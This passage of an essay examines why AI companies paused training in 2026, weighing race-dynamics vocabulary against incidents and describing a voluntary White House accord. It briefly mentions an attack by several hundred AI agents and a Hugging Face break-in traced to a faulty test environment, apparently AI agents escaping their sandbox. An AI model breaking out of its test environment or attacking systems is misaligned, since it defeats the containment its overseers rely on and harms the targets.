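| February 2026 | Yes | None disclosed | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate |
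| August 2026 | Yes | Yes | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training |
| September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Amodei called for a common pace, and Altman agreed |

The vocabulary was available every time, so it alone can't explain why the companies behaved differently in August. Structural reasoning even supported the opposite decision in February. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company's safety policy would no longer have it pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is the same argument a herder makes for adding an animal to a shared pasture.

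The incidents fit the timing much better, and they supplied the kind of evidence that might change minds. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's podcast, where Tegmark had talked about Moloch. Speakers who disagreed about existential risk mostly agreed on the present facts and on what would be bad, but disagreed about what would happen and what would cause it. A new name does little to settle that kind of disagreement, whereas an attack by several hundred agents is evidence that both sides have to explain. But AI systems had also become far more capable since 2023, which could have caused both the attacks and the alarm.

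The vocabulary may still have influenced how people interpreted the incidents. The Hugging Face break-in could have been seen only as the result of a faulty test environment, but within two months leading executives were discussing the speed of the whole industry. Three years of argument about races and pauses probably made that step easier, as Kingdon would expect. To test this, a historian would need internal messages from July showing when executives began to connect the break-in with competition, and whether they used terms they had already encountered.

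Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model of its own, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The accord is voluntary and provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A company could follow all of these provisions and still develop AI as fast as its fastest rival.
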